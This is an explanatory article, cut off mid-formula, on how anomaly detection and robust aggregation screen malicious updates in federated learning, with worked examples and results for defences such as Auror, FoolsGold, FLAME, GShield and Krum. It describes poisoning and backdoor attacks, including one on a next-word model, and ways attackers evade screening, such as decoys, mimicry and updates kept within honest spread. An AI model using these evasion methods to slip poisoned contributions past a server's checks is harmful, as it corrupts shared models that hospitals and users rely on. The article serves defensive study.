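# Anomaly detection against malicious contributions in collaborative learning: how it works, what it costs and whom it wrongly flags

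## What do contributors send, and how can some of them do harm?

Collaborative learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties. Each party, whether a phone, a person or a hospital, is a contributor. In the best-known form, federated learning, contributors keep their data and send a central server only the changes to the model that they compute from it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with mobile phones in mind. *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), lists uses of federated learning that include next-word prediction on Google's Gboard keyboard, the personalisation of Apple's Siri and credit rating at the Chinese bank WeBank. In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, Tölle, Garthe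 and colleagues (2025) trained models on 8,104 heart scans across eight German university hospitals that could not pool their records.

The operator of a collaborative learning system cannot guarantee that every contributor is honest. A few may send material meant to damage the shared model or plant some behaviour in it. One defence, anomaly detection, compares the contributions that arrive together and discards those that look abnormal. Its well-known weaknesses are that the work grows with the number of contributions and that it discards some contributions from honest people.

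### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server picks some of the available contributors and sends each of them the current model, which is a list of *d* numbers called parameters. Even a small digit recogniser that McMahan and colleagues trained had 1,663,370 parameters. Each contributor then trains the model on its own data. It runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, and moves on to the next batch. It may go through all its data several times. The contributor then subtracts the model it received from the resulting local model and sends back the difference, which *BaFFLe* (2020), a proposal for detecting attacks, defines as the update. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the shared model and begins the next round.

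A collaborative learning system built on phones typically selects 50 to 5,000 devices for each round and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds, while a federation of organisations has 2 to 100 members in total, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019).

The average gives more weight to contributors with more data. Write *G* for the shared model, *U*ₖ for the update from contributor *k*, *m*ₖ for the number of training examples that this contributor holds, and *M* for the total held by the *n* contributors in the round. Then

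new *G* = *G* + (*m*₁/*M*)·*U*₁ + (*m*₂/*M*)·*U*₂ + … + (*m*ₙ/*M*)·*U*ₙ

McMahan and colleagues average the local models themselves, which comes to the same thing because the weights add up to one.

This rule lets a single contributor control the result. Suppose five contributors have equal amounts of data, and four honest ones send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.1 for one parameter. If the fifth is also honest and sends 1.0, the mean is 1.0. If the fifth instead wants the parameter to move by −4, it sends −24, because the other four values add up to 4.0 and (4.0 − 24)/5 = −4. The parameter then moves four times as far as it should, in the wrong direction.

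The same attack works with other numbers. To force an equally weighted average of *n* contributions to any target *T*, an attacker sends *nT* minus the sum of the other contributions, and it can do this for all *d* parameters at once. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved more generally, in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, that if the server adds up contributions with fixed non-zero weights, one malicious contributor can set the result to any value. ("Byzantine" describes a participant that may behave in any way at all.) Their attacker knows what everybody else has sent. This is a strong assumption, but a rough guess works nearly as well. If the attacker in the example knew nothing about the other four contributions and sent 5 × (−4) = −20, the mean would still fall to −3.2. The median of the five values, by contrast, is 1.0 whether the fifth contributor sends 1.0 or −24.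 Combining contributions with rules like the median is called robust aggregation, and it is closely related to anomaly detection.

### What the server can and cannot inspect

Some contributors send their training examples, such as film ratings, photo tags or emails marked as spam. Others compute on their own data and send only the result, such as a model update. *AUROR*, a 2016 defence by Shen, Tople and Saxena, calls the first direct collaboration and the second indirect collaboration.

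A server that holds raw examples can inspect them. It can compare an example's label with those of similar examples, or apply a test that the US standards institute NIST (2025) describes in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. In that test, the server trains with and without the example and leaves it out if including it lowers accuracy. Inspection does not catch every attack, and the real incidents that NIST lists all used raw examples. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's spam filter, and someone fed the malware-scanning service VirusTotal doctored samples of a family of ransomware until it misclassified the family. NIST lists no attack on a federated system, and researchers' knowledge of poisoned updates comes largely from experiments.

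The server can check much less when contributors send updates. It receives *d* numbers, and nothing in them proves that they came from real data, or from any data. Blanchard and colleagues consider having contributors send their data too, so that someone else can repeat the computation, but reject this because the repetition would take as much work as distributing the computation had saved. In federated learning, it would also give up the privacy that people chose the method for. Tölle and colleagues faced a similar problem without an attacker. They could not look at the labels that doctors had drawn at the eight hospitals, so they compared the relative positions of anatomical landmarks across sites, which reveals gross inconsistencies without disclosing anything about a patient. This check suits sites that trust each other, but a hostile site could report false positions as easily as a false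 update.

Updates are not perfectly private either. McMahan and colleagues point out that for a simple model based on word counts, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal which words a user has typed. Some systems therefore hide individual updates even from the server. *Data Amount Heterogeneity Improves Performance in Federated Learning for Neuroimaging* (Kurian, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain-imaging federation in which the sites encrypt their parameters and the server combines them without decrypting them, which makes a bad update harder to detect.

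An attacker in a federated system can do harm in two ways. It can corrupt its own data and then train as instructed, which limits the harm to what training on bad data can cause. Or it can ignore the data and send any update it chooses, like the −24 above. NIST calls this second method model poisoning.

### What attackers want

Poisoning is the general term for contributions meant to damage the shared model or to plant a chosen behaviour in it. The crudest kind, which NIST calls availability poisoning and Zhang and colleagues call untargeted, makes the model worse at everything. A simple way to do it is to compute an honest update and reverse its sign, which counteracts the other contributors' updates. Anyone who measures the model's accuracy will notice the damage. NIST judges that such attacks usually need a large share of the contributors. The proof that a single contributor is enough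 applies to a plain average with no limit on the size of the values, and even a crude limit would stop the −24. An attacker who has to keep values within plausible bounds needs other contributors to take part.

Poisoning can also aim at one class of inputs. To make the model read handwritten ones as threes, for example, an attacker labels the ones in its own training data as threes (label flipping) and trains as usual. Shen and colleagues tried this on a collaborative system with no defence. With 10% of participants malicious, the attack succeeded in up to 99% of cases on handwritten digits. On German traffic signs, which have 43 classes instead of ten, the success rate was 79%. With 30% of participants malicious, the attack also lowered average accuracy on digits by 24%. The networks were small by present standards, and the figures are best read as evidence that the attack can work when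 nobody screens the contributions.

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when an input carries a trigger chosen by the attacker. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a self-driving car reads a stop sign as a speed limit if the sign bears a particular sticker. The model performs normally on every ordinary sign, so a test set without the sticker will not expose the backdoor. NIST reports that most backdoors fade unless the malicious contributors take part regularly. In a phone system, a given device will probably take part only once, as Avent and colleagues note, so an attacker there needs many devices.

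### Honest contributors differ too

Honest updates differ from one another because contributors hold different kinds and amounts of data, and this makes a malicious update harder to spot. Such data are called heterogeneous or non-IID. Data are IID ("independent and identically distributed") when every contributor's examples are drawn at random from the same pool.

Two honest hospitals may send quite different updates. Suppose one has an older MRI scanner with a field strength of 1.5 tesla and sees mostly elderly patients, while the other has a 3-tesla scanner and a children's ward. Each trains the model to make fewer mistakes on its own scans, so its update shifts the parameters to suit its own scanner and patients. Real federations vary in similar ways. The five centres in *Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* supplied between 14 and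 29 patients each, using MRI scanners of both field strengths and varying CT settings. *A paradigm shift toward explainable and federated intelligence*, on brain-tumour imaging, adds differences in scanning protocol, in the mix of diseases and in how doctors annotate. In the German heart study, all eight hospitals had labelled the openings of the coronary arteries, but only a few had labelled calcium deposits.

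Data also vary between phones. In the setting McMahan and colleagues defined, no user's data represent the population, and some users produce far more data than others. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes both effects in a standard handwriting test collection sorted by writer, where writers have distinct styles and widely varying numbers of samples. It reports that the imbalance destabilises training. Such imbalance can also lead anomaly detection to mistake an unusual honest contributor for an attacker.

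### Scores, flags and mistakes

Screening means scoring each contribution in a round for abnormality, then excluding or giving less weight to those that score badly. The server flags a contribution as suspect if its score exceeds a threshold. In the example with five contributors, the score might be the distance from the median. The median is 1.0, so −24 scores 25 and the honest 0.8 scores 0.2. With a threshold of 1, the server flags only the attacker, but with a threshold of 0.15 it also flags the honest contributor who sent 0.8.

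With more contributions it becomes necessary to count the mistakes. Suppose that 100 contributions arrive, 10 of them malicious, and that screening produces these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Honest | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The true-positive rate is the share of malicious contributions that the screening flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest contributions that it flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged contributions that are malicious, here 8 out of 17, or about 47%. Any one of these figures can be misleading on its own. More than half of the contributions flagged in this round are honest, even though the screening catches 80% of malicious contributions and passes 90% of honest ones.

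Researchers can fill in such a table because they plant the attackers themselves. An operator sees only the bottom row.

### Why the majority has to be honest

Every anomaly score needs a reference to compare contributions with. The server has no trusted copy of the correct update, and if it had one, it would have little need for the contributors. In phone systems it generally has no record of past behaviour either, because each round uses a fresh sample of devices that the server cannot look up individually, as Avent and colleagues describe. Most methods therefore treat the bulk of the current round's contributions as normal, which makes sense only if honest contributors are in the majority and resemble one another.

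The first condition limits the number of malicious contributors, *f*, among all *n* contributors. Shen and colleagues require *f* < *n*/2, and *Tolerating Adversarial Attacks and Byzantine Faults in Distributed Machine Learning* (2021) states the same limit as *n* > 2*f*. The method of Blanchard and colleagues has a slightly stricter limit, 2*f* + 2 < *n*. In a federation of eight hospitals, the first limit allows three malicious members and the second allows two. Beyond its limit, a method still selects a group of contributions without raising an alarm, and that group may well come from the attackers.

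The honest majority has to hold in every round, and each round includes only a sample of the phones. If a fifth of all phones were malicious and the server drew at random, a round of 50 would lack an honest majority about twice in a million rounds, but a round of five would lack one about 6% of the time. Larger rounds are safer in this respect but take more work to screen.

The harder condition to meet is that honest updates resemble one another. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates are independent draws from a single distribution centred on the correct direction, and Shen and colleagues expect the indicative features of honest users' updates to follow a similar distribution. In a data centre, the operator can arrange this by giving each machine a random share of the same data. The operator of a federation of phones or hospitals has no data to distribute and has to work with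 whatever data the contributors hold.

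## How does clustering single out suspect contributions?

A clustering algorithm sorts items into groups whose members lie close together. In most clustering defences, the server uses one to find the bulk of a round's contributions and flags whatever lies outside it. A defence called FoolsGold instead treats contributions as suspect when they resemble each other too closely.

### Two groups for each parameter

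Shen and colleagues designed Auror, the oldest of these methods, for contributors who send gradients. A gradient has one number per parameter, showing how that parameter should change to reduce the error. The contributors add random noise to these numbers for privacy before sending them. Mislabelled training data hardly affects most of the numbers but clearly shifts a few. Auror therefore examines each parameter separately and looks for those where the contributors' numbers form two separate groups.

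The clustering uses k-means, a standard algorithm that divides values into a preset number of groups, here two. K-means starts with two provisional centres, assigns each value to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these steps until no value changes group. Suppose six contributors send 0.001, 0.002, 0.001, 0.003, 0.031 and 0.029 for one parameter, and the provisional centres are 0.002 and 0.003. The first three values join the lower centre and the other three join the upper one, so the centres move to about 0.0013 and 0.021. The value 0.003 is now closer to the lower centre, so it joins the lower group. The centres then move to 0.00175 and 0.030, and the algorithm stops because no other value changes group.

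K-means returns two groups whether or not the data contain two. Auror therefore compares the gap between the two centres with a limit, α, which Shen and colleagues set at 0.02 for handwritten digits and 0.0045 for German traffic signs. The gap in the example, 0.02825, exceeds 0.02, so Auror counts the parameter as "indicative" and treats the smaller group, the contributors who sent 0.031 and 0.029, as suspicious. If those two had sent 0.004 and 0.002, k-means would still have split the six contributors into two groups, with centres at 0.0015 and 0.0035, but the gap of 0.002 would have been below the limit.

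Auror repeats the procedure for every parameter over the first 10 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when honest and malicious gradients differ enough to tell apart. It excludes only contributors who appear in the suspicious group for more than 50% of the indicative parameters, and the server then trains the model without them. This assumes that the same contributors stay throughout training, which hospitals may do but phones generally do not.

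Shen and colleagues tested Auror with 30 contributors, of whom 10% to 30% were malicious. Each contributor held 2,000 images of digits or 1,300 of traffic signs. The attackers filled their entire data sets with copies of images from one class, all with the same wrong label. Auror caught every attacker at every proportion tested. After Auror excluded them, the attack succeeded in fewer than 5% of cases, and the model lost at most 3% of its accuracy on digits and none on signs.

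Some honest contributors also landed in suspicious groups. In the test where attackers passed off sevens as eights, Auror found 64 indicative parameters, all in the network's final layer, and two honest contributors were in the smaller group for three of them. In one test on signs, two honest contributors were in the smaller group for two of the nine indicative parameters. Both shares are far below the 50% limit. Shen and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate, and the small loss of accuracy doesn't reveal it, because wrongly excluding two or three of 30 contributors who hold equal shares of one data collection would hardly affect the model.

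The conditions also favoured the defence, because the attackers' data contained only mislabelled images. Shen and colleagues also tested attackers who mislabelled only part of their data to make the model read fives as threes. When 20% of contributors were malicious, Auror caught all of them if 18% of their data was poisoned but none if 14% was, and in the latter case the attack succeeded 34% of the time. Shen and colleagues conclude that an attacker who evades Auror misses the goal. That depends on the goal, since a model that reads a third of all fives as threes is of little use for sorting cheques. The sudden drop from full detection to none also shows how much detection depends on α, whose right value depends on data that the server cannot see.

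### Too much resemblance as a warning sign

Auror looks at parameters separately. Most later methods compare whole contributions, and many do so by cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For contributions *a* and *b* with *d* values each,

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*_d*b*_d) / (|*a*|·|*b*|)

where |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Length has no effect on it. The contributions (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a cosine similarity of 1, although the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between them is about 20. The contributions (1, 2) and (2, −1) are only about 3 apart, but their similarity is 0. An attacker who multiplies an update by ten to give it more influence therefore looks no different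 by this measure.

FoolsGold uses cosine similarity to defend against an attacker who takes part under many identities, known as sybils. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) shows that such an attacker can succeed with only two. In its experiment, ten honest contributors each held images of a single digit, while the sybils held images of ones labelled as sevens. The finished model misclassified 35.9% of ones as sevens with one sybil and 96.2% with two, because two sybils outweighed the only honest contributor who held any ones.

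An attacker who can open accounts at will can outnumber the honest contributors, so Fung and colleagues looked for a sign of attack that does not depend on an honest majority. The attacker's accounts, called sybils, all push the model towards the same goal, so their updates resemble each other more than those of honest contributors, whose data differ.

A single round does not show this reliably. Each contributor computes its update from a small random batch of examples, and the direction varies with the batch. FoolsGold therefore works from each contributor's history:

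1. The server keeps a running total of the updates from each contributor.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between every pair of totals, concentrating on the parameters that matter most to the model's predictions.
3. It finds the highest similarity that each contributor has with any other.
4. The higher this value, the less weight the contributor's update gets in the new model.

In an example with four contributors and two parameters, the honest contributors' totals are (3, 1) and (−1, 2), and two sybils' totals are (2, −2) and (4, −3.5). The sybils' similarity to each other is 0.998, even though one total is nearly twice as long as the other. The first honest contributor's highest similarity to anyone is 0.51, and the second's is −0.14. The server would therefore reduce the sybils' weight to almost nothing. The sybils could avoid this by sending updates in different directions, but Fung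 and colleagues point out that this would weaken the attack.

FoolsGold works without an estimate of the number of attackers or an honest majority, but it requires at least one honest contributor with data for every class, and the server must see each update separately. FoolsGold also has to compare every pair of contributors and store each one's update history, which *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) identifies as a limit on its scale. Phone systems generally lack these histories.

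FoolsGold's main weakness is that it relies on similarity to detect attackers, so it can mistake two honest contributors with similar data for sybils and miss a lone attacker, who resembles no one else. It therefore suits federations in which honest contributors' data differ widely, which is where Auror has the most trouble.

### Density in place of a fixed number of groups

An attacker who knows that the server will form two groups can use decoys. Suppose nine contributors send values for one parameter. Five honest ones send 0.001, 0.001, 0.002, 0.002 and 0.003. Two attackers planting a backdoor send 0.030 and 0.031, and two accomplices send much larger values, 0.200 and 0.210. K-means puts the accomplices in one group, with its centre at 0.205, and everybody else in the other, with its centre at 0.010. The server excludes the accomplices as the minority and accepts the backdoor values along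 with the honest ones.

In *FLAME*, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this failure of k-means on real model updates and proposed using HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, instead. K-means must assign every item to a group, however badly it fits. HDBSCAN looks for regions where items lie close together, using the data to determine how close they must be, and treats anything outside those regions as an outlier. Users don't have to specify the number of groups in advance.

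The algorithm first links the nine values above into a single network, using the shortest possible connections. The links among the five honest values are at most 0.001 long, the link between the two backdoor values is 0.001, and the link between the two decoys is 0.010. A link of 0.027 connects the honest values to the backdoor values, and one of 0.169 connects the backdoor values to the decoys. The algorithm then merges the values into larger and larger groups, starting with the shortest links.

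FLAME accepts only a group that contains more than half of the contributors, here at least five. Three groups qualify: the honest five, the seven that include the backdoor values, and all nine. HDBSCAN selects the honest five because they have the most even density, while each of the larger groups has a wide gap in it. The server excludes the other four contributors, whether they belong to one attack or several.

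FLAME applies HDBSCAN to whole contributions, using the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity). This detects contributions that point in an unusual direction, but it misses those that point in a normal direction and are too long, as well as those that an attacker deliberately keeps close to the honest ones. FLAME has two further steps for these cases.

The first is clipping, which limits the length of each update. The server takes the median length, *S*, of all *n* updates, including those it has excluded, and shortens any accepted update longer than *S* to length *S*. If five updates have lengths 2, 3, 3, 4 and 40, then *S* is 3, and the server multiplies every value in the longest one by 3/40. As long as most contributors are honest, attackers cannot push the median beyond the range of honest lengths. Honest updates become shorter in later rounds, and the limit falls with them.

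After averaging the clipped updates with equal weights, the server adds a small random number to every parameter of the new model. This noise degrades what remains of a backdoor, but also everything else the model has learnt, so the server should add as little as possible. FLAME sets the noise's standard deviation to 0.001 × *S* for images and text and 0.01 × *S* for network traffic. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this kind of noise removes backdoors in linear models, but rely on experiments for neural networks.

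DeepSight, a related defence from 2022, uses other measures besides direction to cluster contributions. The server feeds the same random inputs to all the contributed models and compares their outputs. It also uses the changes in each model's final layer to estimate how varied the labels in its training data were, since an attacker's data often contain an unusual share of one label. DeepSight groups the models with HDBSCAN and rejects a group if enough of its members look suspicious. A small group of honest contributors with unusual data can therefore remain in training, whereas FLAME would exclude it because of its size.

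### How much of the work the clustering does

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME and the older defences against an attack called constrain-and-scale, in which attackers train a backdoored model and keep it close to the honest ones. The tests covered predicting the next word in Reddit comments, classifying small photographs (the standard CIFAR-10 collection) and detecting malware in the network traffic of household devices. Each cell in the table gives the backdoor's success rate, then the model's accuracy on its normal task, both in per cent.

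| Defence | Reddit | Photographs | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – / 22.7 | – / 92.2 | – / 100.0 |
| Attack, no defence | 100.0 / 22.6 | 81.9 / 89.8 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Auror | 100.0 / 22.5 | 100.0 / 26.1 | 100.0 / 96.6 |
| FoolsGold | 0.0 / 22.5 | 100.0 / 52.3 | 100.0 / 99.2 |
| FLAME | 0.0 / 22.3 | 0.0 / 91.9 | 0.0 / 99.8 |

Auror failed on all three tasks, and on photographs it was worse than having no defence. None of the contributors it excluded were malicious. Throwing out honest contributions strengthens the attack, because it increases the attackers' share of those that remain. FoolsGold singled out exactly the attackers on Reddit, where each contributor's data came from a different person. It failed on photographs, which the researchers had distributed at random, so honest contributors resembled each other.

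FLAME's clustering did not find all the attackers, despite its zeros. On photographs, about 14% of the contributions it accepted were malicious, and the later steps had to deal with them. The clustering also excluded many honest contributions. Only 22% of those it excluded on Reddit, 24% on photographs and 60% on network traffic were malicious. (Nguyen and colleagues call this figure the true-positive rate, but their formula is for precision.) The rule about group size partly explains these wrongful exclusions. A group needs only a bare majority, so FLAME can discard nearly half of a round's contributions, and if a fifth of the contributors are malicious, most of a discarded half must be honest.

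Clustering reduces the noise that the server needs to add. In a test on network traffic with 40 attackers among 100 contributors, noise alone removed the backdoor only at a standard deviation of 0.10, which cut the model's normal accuracy to 54%. When the server clustered the contributions first, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy was 80.5%. Adding clipping restored accuracy to 100%.

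Clustering can fail when there is no clear gap between malicious and honest contributions. Nguyen and colleagues created this situation by giving each of 80 attackers among 200 contributors a different share of poisoned data, between 5% and 20%. Used alone, clustering excluded no attackers, and the backdoor worked every time. The complete FLAME still reduced the backdoor's success to zero, although only about 6% of the contributions it excluded were malicious. In this case clipping and noise stopped the attack, and the exclusions removed mostly honest contributors with almost no benefit.

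Researchers have also disagreed about what counts as FLAME. A group that attacked federated training of graph neural networks, which learn from data about connections, reported getting past it. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the group had implemented only FLAME's clustering and later corrected its statement.

### Converting updates to symbols before clustering

Cosine similarity can also fail, because attackers can craft updates that point in nearly the same direction as honest ones. In *FLAegis*, Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025) try to make such updates easier to tell apart by converting their values into symbols before comparing them. The technique, called SAX, comes from time-series analysis. FLAegis divides the range of values into 45 bands of equal width and replaces each value with the symbol for its band.

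If the values run from −0.45 to 0.45, each band is 0.02 wide and one boundary lies at 0.03. The values 0.029 and 0.031 then get different symbols although they are only 0.002 apart, while 0.011 and 0.029 get the same one. The conversion erases differences within a band, so the statement by Mármol Campos and colleagues that it amplifies small differences holds only for those that cross a boundary.

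The server next computes the cosine similarity between all pairs of converted contributions and applies spectral clustering. This method treats contributors as points in a network and their similarities as the strength of the links between them. The server puts the similarities in a matrix *W* and the sum of each row on the diagonal of a second matrix *D*, then analyses *L* = *D* − *W*. If the network splits into groups with no links between them, the number of independent solutions of *Lx* = 0 equals the number of groups. Real groups have weak links between them, so the solutions are approximate.

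If spectral clustering finds a single group, FLAegis accepts every contributor. If it finds more, the server splits the contributors in two with k-means and excludes the smaller group. This step resembles Auror's and also requires attackers to be in the minority. FLAegis then combines the remaining contributions using a form of robust aggregation. For each parameter, it uses a Fourier transform to estimate where the contributors' values are densest and takes that point instead of the mean.

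Mármol Campos and colleagues tested FLAegis on handwritten characters sorted by writer, with 50 contributors averaging 1,315 samples each. Detection accuracy, the share of all contributors, honest and malicious, that the server classified correctly, was 100% against label flipping and two kinds of manipulated update when 10% to 40% of contributors were malicious. Two subtler attacks, min-max and min-sum, push the update as far as possible in a harmful direction while keeping it within the normal spread. Against these, detection accuracy was at least 95% when 20% or more of contributors were malicious, but only 73% when 10% were.

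When 10% of contributors are malicious, an accuracy of 73% is worse than doing nothing, because a server that flags nobody classifies 90% of contributors correctly. With no attackers, FLAegis scored between 76% and 82%, so it excluded roughly a fifth of the honest contributors.

In another attack, called mimic, all the attackers copy one honest contributor whose update is unusual. Each copy looks honest, and the harm comes from repetition. When 40% of contributors were attackers, the conversion to symbols lowered detection accuracy from 100% to 82%. FoolsGold's test for excessive resemblance should work better against this attack, though it would also penalise the honest contributor being copied.

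As with FLAME, the later step, here robust aggregation, often makes up for poor detection. Under the mimic attack with 40% attackers, the finished model classified 82% of characters correctly, against 84.5% for plain averaging with no attack. When Mármol Campos and colleagues replaced robust aggregation with plain averaging, accuracy under the attack fell to 59%. Where detection was perfect, plain averaging did slightly better than robust aggregation.

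### Learning in advance what is normal

All these methods compare contributors with one another while an attack may be under way. In *GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025), the server instead learns what honest contributions look like during initial "safe rounds" and checks later ones against that standard.

In a safe round, the server takes the final-layer part of each gradient, the layer where Auror had also found all its indicative parameters. It computes cosine similarities between contributors, divides them into two groups with k-means and keeps the larger, denser group. In these rounds, the aim is to leave out honest contributions of poor quality. The server records the mean and standard deviation of the similarities within the group it keeps. At the end of the safe rounds, it averages these into μ and σ, which describe a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

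From then on, each contributor gets a similarity score *s*, and the server computes

distance = |*s* − μ| / σ

GShield excludes contributors whose distance exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose μ is 0.80, σ is 0.05 and the threshold is 2. A contributor with a score of 0.72 has a distance of 1.6 and stays in, while one with a score of 0.60 has a distance of 4 and is excluded. The formula ignores the sign of the difference, so GShield can exclude contributors for too much resemblance as well as too little. A score of 0.95, for example, has a distance of 3 and also leads to exclusion. The server no longer has to exclude a minority group in every round and can accept everyone if all the scores are normal.

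Sameera and colleagues say that GShield makes no assumptions about how data are distributed and needs no clean auxiliary data. However, it makes a strong assumption that the initial rounds are safe. An attacker who is present from the start can influence μ and σ, and the server cannot confirm that a round was safe. The standard also stays fixed after those rounds, although honest contributors may agree more or less with one another as the model improves.

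The experiments met this assumption by design, since the attackers joined only after 5, 10 or 15 safe rounds. Half of the 50 contributors, who held heterogeneous data, took part in each round, and the attackers flipped the labels of one class. Sameera and colleagues measured how much of that class the finished model still classified correctly. On the network traffic dataset CIC-Darknet2020, with 25% of contributors malicious and five safe rounds, the figure was 77% with GShield and less than 0.3% with each of four rival defences, including FLAME. With 15 safe rounds, GShield's figure was 62%, so a longer period of learning did not help in this case.

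The differences were much smaller on pictures of clothing. With 25% malicious contributors and five safe rounds, GShield's model recognised 92% of the attacked class, while its rivals' models recognised between 81% and 89%. After 15 safe rounds, the GShield and FLAME models both recognised 94%. FLAME failed almost completely on CIC-Darknet2020 but had a perfect record on network traffic in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, which used different data and a different attack. In both cases, the designers of the winning defence ran the comparison. The GShield results also describe the finished model, which may recognise the attacked class well even if the server excluded many honest contributors during training.

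## How do statistical tests score contributions without clustering them?

In many defences, the server scores each contribution by its distance from some reference, without grouping contributions, and then excludes or down-weights those with the worst scores. The reference may be the other contributions in the round, a description of normal contributions learnt beforehand, the contributor's past contributions, or the accuracy of the shared model. Each choice requires the server to have different information in advance.

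### Distance to the nearest contributions

Krum, the method that Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, compares contributions within a round. The server first has to assume a number of malicious contributors, *f*. It then scores each contribution by its squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 others that lie nearest to it:

score of *i* = sum of |*V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ|² over the *n* − *f* − 2 contributions *j* nearest to *i*

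The contribution with the lowest score becomes the round's update, and the server discards all the others. With five contributions of one value each and *f* = 1, each score covers the two nearest neighbours:

| Contribution | Two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
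| 3.0 | 1.2 and 1.1 | 3.24 + 3.61 = 6.85 |

The values 1.0 and 1.1 tie, and Krum takes the one from the contributor with the lower identification number.

Two attackers working together can defeat a rule that adds up each contribution's squared distances to all the others and accepts the one with the lowest total. Suppose five honest contributors send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, one attacker sends 31 and the other sends 6. The mean of all seven values is 6, and the mean is always the point with the smallest total squared distance to all the values. The 6 therefore scores about 750, while every honest value scores more than 900 because of its distance to the 31. The first attacker's contribution is rejected, but it gets the second one accepted. Krum, with *f* = 2, counts only the three nearest neighbours. The 6 then scores about 72, and no honest value scores more than 0.14.

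Krum may still select a malicious contribution, but only if it is close to the honest ones. When Krum scores an honest contribution, it ignores the *f* + 1 others furthest from it. At most *f* of those are malicious, so at least one is honest, and every neighbour that Krum counts is at least as close as that honest one. Blanchard and colleagues use this to bound the distance between the contribution Krum selects and the correct direction.

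Besides the limit on *f*, their guarantee requires honest contributions to vary little compared with the length of the true gradient, and the permitted variation shrinks as *n* and *f* grow. By their formula, with 20 contributors of whom four are malicious, the typical distance between an honest contribution and the true gradient must be less than about a tenth of that gradient's length. Computing on a batch 100 times as large cuts random variation by a factor of ten, but it doesn't reduce variation caused by differences between contributors' data. The true gradient also shrinks as the model approaches its best state, which makes the condition harder to meet.

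Krum also discards most of the honest work because it keeps only one of the *n* contributions. Multi-Krum keeps several of the best-scoring contributions and averages them. In the example with five contributions, keeping four gives 1.05, whereas the plain mean is 1.44. Bulyan, another variant, applies Krum repeatedly to select a set of contributions, then combines them parameter by parameter, leaving out extreme values. This protects against a contribution that looks ordinary overall but has a few very abnormal parameters.

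According to Zhang and colleagues, Krum and Multi-Krum are robust to crude attacks such as random noise or reversed signs, which still have a notable effect on Auror. More careful attackers keep their values within the spread of honest ones. In an attack called "A Little Is Enough", they estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter, then shift their own values from that mean by a small multiple of the standard deviation. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, 10 attackers among 50 contributors would shift each value by only about 0.25 standard deviations. Such a contribution is closer to the honest ones than they typically are to one another, so Krum may well select it.

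### The direction in which contributions differ most

A spectral method called DnC ("divide and conquer") looks for attackers who push together in one direction. If enough of them do so, the contributions in the round will vary more along that direction than along any other. The server proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a random sample of the *d* parameters, because analysing all of them would take too much work.
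2. It subtracts the average contribution from each contribution, so that the values are centred on zero.
3. It finds the direction along which the centred contributions vary most, known as the first principal component.
4. It measures how far each contribution extends along that direction and squares the result.
5. It removes a fixed share of the contributions, those with the largest squares.

Suppose four honest participants contribute (1, 2), (2, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 2), and a malicious one contributes (9, 9). The average is (3, 3), and subtracting it from each contribution leaves (−2, −1), (−1, −2), (−2, −2), (−1, −1) and (6, 6). These vary most along the diagonal, where both parameters rise together. The squared distances from the average along this diagonal are 4.5, 4.5, 8 and 2 for the honest contributions and 72 for the malicious one, which the server removes.

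DnC, like Krum, needs an estimate of *f*, because the server has to choose what share of contributions to remove. It also depends on the attack being the largest source of variation. If the contributors are hospitals with two types of scanner, the main direction of variation may separate the scanners, and DnC will then remove the hospitals furthest out along it.

*Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, 2023) tested DnC and Multi-Krum on image recognition with 80 of 100 contributors malicious, far more than either method allows for. On handwritten digits, the model's accuracy with DnC was 11% to 21% across four attacks, about as bad as with plain averaging. With Multi-Krum, accuracy was at most 25% in three of the attacks but reached 80% in the fourth, which used random noise. This is probably because noisy contributions resemble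 each other as little as they resemble honest ones, so the 20 honest contributions were still the closest to one another.

### A fitted picture of normal contributions

GShield learns in advance what is normal from a single number per contributor, but the same idea works with several measurements at once. An elliptic envelope assumes that the measurements of honest contributions follow a multidimensional bell curve, draws an ellipse around most of them, and treats anything outside it as suspect.

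The usual measure of how far out a contribution lies is the Mahalanobis distance. If *x* is the list of measurements for one contribution, μ the average list and Σ the table of how the measurements vary individually and together (the covariance matrix), then

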